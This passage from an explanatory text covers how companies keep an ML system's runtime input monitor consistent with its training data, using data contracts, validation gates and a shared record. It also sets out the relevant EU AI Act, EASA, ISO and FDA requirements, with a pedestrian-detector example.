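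Two teams can also bind themselves with a *data contract*. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes this as an agreement between producers and users of data about its format, meaning, quality and delivery. (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle.) Work on code, data and models proceeds at different speeds, and Alenezi proposes connecting the three through contracts instead of forcing them onto one schedule. The paper defines a system's configuration as

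*c* = (*k*, *d*, *f*, θ, *p*, *e*)

where *k* is the version of the code, *d* the data, *f* the definitions of the features, θ the trained weights, *p* any prompts and *e* the computing environment. A change to any of them can change what the system does. A monitor adds at least its reference statistics, calibration set and alarm threshold. If the contract lists all nine items by version, release software can refuse any combination that the teams have not tested together.

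Alenezi also describes validation gates, which use a sample to decide whether a configuration is acceptable. A gate is sound at level δ if it passes an unacceptable configuration with probability at most δ. Suppose the contract allows silent extrapolation on at most 2% of images, and the gate passes a release only if a random sample contains no such case. With a sample of 149 images, a release above the limit passes less than 5% of the time, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.049. But the gate also blocks slightly more than half of good releases with a true rate of 0.5%. The teams would do better to use a larger sample and allow a small number of silent extrapolations in it.

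A contract can only enforce what the teams thought to write down. If both teams define rain wrongly, every automatic check will still pass. The contract also does not determine who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Alenezi's proposal is conceptual, and Alenezi acknowledges that researchers have not adequately measured how much such practices help.

For a system that can injure people, the best choice is probably to divide the responsibility. The data team knows enough to write the data record and compute the statistics, while a safety team is better placed to test the monitor and propose the threshold. A system-level owner can then approve the release, and the contract can block untested combinations. A company of ten people cannot staff all of these roles, but someone who did not choose the training data can at least test the monitor.

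### When developer and deployer are different companies

A carmaker may buy its pedestrian detector from a supplier that treats the training data as a trade secret. The supplier may never see images from the streets where the cars drive. Each company then has only part of the information needed to match the monitor to the data.

The supplier can share most of what the monitor needs without handing over any images. It can give the number of training images and the model's error rate for each condition, the known gaps, and the definitions of terms such as "night". It can also deliver the reference statistics with the model, as developers can with the stored values of the drift test D3M.

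The carmaker has to provide local calibration images and confirmed errors, because a threshold set on the supplier's data may give a different false-alarm rate on the carmaker's roads. The carmaker should be responsible for local calibration and for keeping the cars within the declared conditions, and the supplier for keeping the data record accurate and announcing every model update in advance. Their contract also has to state who may change the threshold, because a carmaker that wants fewer false alarms could otherwise raise it without knowing which gaps this exposes.

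If a supplier refuses to disclose even the counts, the carmaker can test the detector on its own labelled images and set the monitor to accept only conditions in which the detector has passed. This costs more and has to be repeated for every update, but it does not depend on the supplier's description of the data.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. It distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Four of its articles concern data and monitoring.

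| Article | Main requirements | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data that is as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose; identify data gaps | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 17 | Run a quality management system that covers data management and post-market monitoring and sets out staff responsibilities | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
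| 26 | Follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation, and ensure that any input data under the deployer's control is relevant and representative | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

The first of the two later dates applies to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the second to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by then, the one on quality management.

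Article 72 requires a provider to gather evidence, some of which may come from deployers, on whether its system still complies with the Act. This post-market monitoring is different from runtime monitoring, but a runtime monitor's alarm log could be part of the evidence. The article's general start date has passed, but it has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

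None of the four articles applies directly to the pedestrian detector or the landing aid. Cars, aircraft and trains are in a group of products that remain mainly under their own sector's laws, and only a few of the Act's provisions cover them. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 regulation moved machinery into this group, so the factory robot from the first section would also belong to it. A sepsis alert sold in Europe as a medical device could fall under all four articles from August 2028, but the Commission may limit some requirements where medical-device law already gives equal protection.

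The Act also sets duties between companies in its amended Article 25, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. A provider and the supplier of a model or component must specify in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If another company becomes the provider, for example by substantially modifying the system, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Breaches can lead to fines. Article 25 does not mention coverage counts or reference statistics, so companies that need them should name them in the agreement.

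The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) connects data and monitoring more directly. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) asks the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) to define the model's operational design domain and set requirements for the data. The input monitoring mentioned earlier refers to the same domain, so one definition guides both the choice of data and the design of the monitor, and the applicant has to account for both. Someone in that organisation still has to keep the two consistent.

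The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in 2024. Heyn and colleagues had listed it as an emerging standard. It covers training data and safety measures during operation, so it partly addresses their interviewees' complaint that older standards gave little guidance on data. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

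In its 2024 guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that a medical device manufacturer describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. Once the agency has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The testing part of the plan covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates, so a manufacturer could plan to recalibrate a monitor whenever it retrains the model. Manufacturers do not have to submit such a plan.

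None of these rules makes a named person responsible for keeping a monitor's statistics and threshold consistent with the training data. The AI Act, EASA and the FDA each place most of the relevant duties on one company, as provider, applicant or manufacturer. That company has to assign the job itself, and it cannot easily blame a mismatch on one of its teams. Under the AI Act, a natural place to assign the job is the description of staff responsibilities that Article 17 already requires from providers.

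### A minimal shared record

Whoever gets the job needs a single record that both teams use. All details in the example below are invented. It describes the pedestrian detector at a stage when the company has declared it fit for city streets by day and night, in dry weather and rain.

| Entry | Illustrative content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Dataset 4.2, with a list of its 100,000 training files; used for detector 4.2 and monitor 4.2 | Data team |
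| Covered conditions (at least 1,000 images each) | Dry day: 80,000; rainy day: 17,000; dry night: 3,000. "Night" begins at the end of civil twilight; "rain" means that the rain sensor is active | Data team |
| Known gaps | Rainy night: no images. Wheelchair users at night: 12 images | Both teams |
| Reference statistics | Mean and covariance of 512 activations, computed with detector 4.2 on dataset 4.2 | Data team |
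| Calibration set | Set 17: 999 acceptable images, one from each of 999 drives in covered conditions, none used in training | Safety team |
| Threshold and budget | Budget: 1% false alarms in covered conditions. Threshold: a squared distance of 593, the 990th smallest calibration score. Separate rule: always raise an alarm on rainy nights | Safety team |
| Named approver | Ingrid Holm, system safety lead, 3 November 2026 | System owner |
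| Events that force recalibration | Retraining; any change to the training files, camera or image software; a new declared condition; a false-alarm rate above 2% in a monthly labelled sample | Both teams |

Rainy nights have a separate rule because the detector was trained on both rain and darkness, so an image that combines them may still produce familiar activations. A clock and a rain sensor can detect the combination directly. A similar rule can't make up for the shortage of wheelchair users at night in the training data, because the car would have to recognise a wheelchair user before applying it. Before signing, Holm therefore has to decide whether the detector's test results for this group are good enough to allow its use at night at all.

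Suppose the data team later deletes 400 badly labelled night images and retrains the detector. The file list no longer matches dataset 4.2, so the release software blocks the new detector from running with the old monitor. Dry nights still have 2,600 images and remain covered. The two teams then rebuild the monitor in the order given earlier, and Holm approves version 4.3 or sends it back.

The safety team should relabel a random sample of images to check the counts, since a completed record can still contain errors. Holm also needs the authority to stop a release, since an approver who cannot refuse has no control over what is released.

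The company should also keep every old version of the record. After a crash, investigators need to know which data, monitor and threshold the car was using that day, and they may ask for such details, as NHTSA did in its letter to Tesla.
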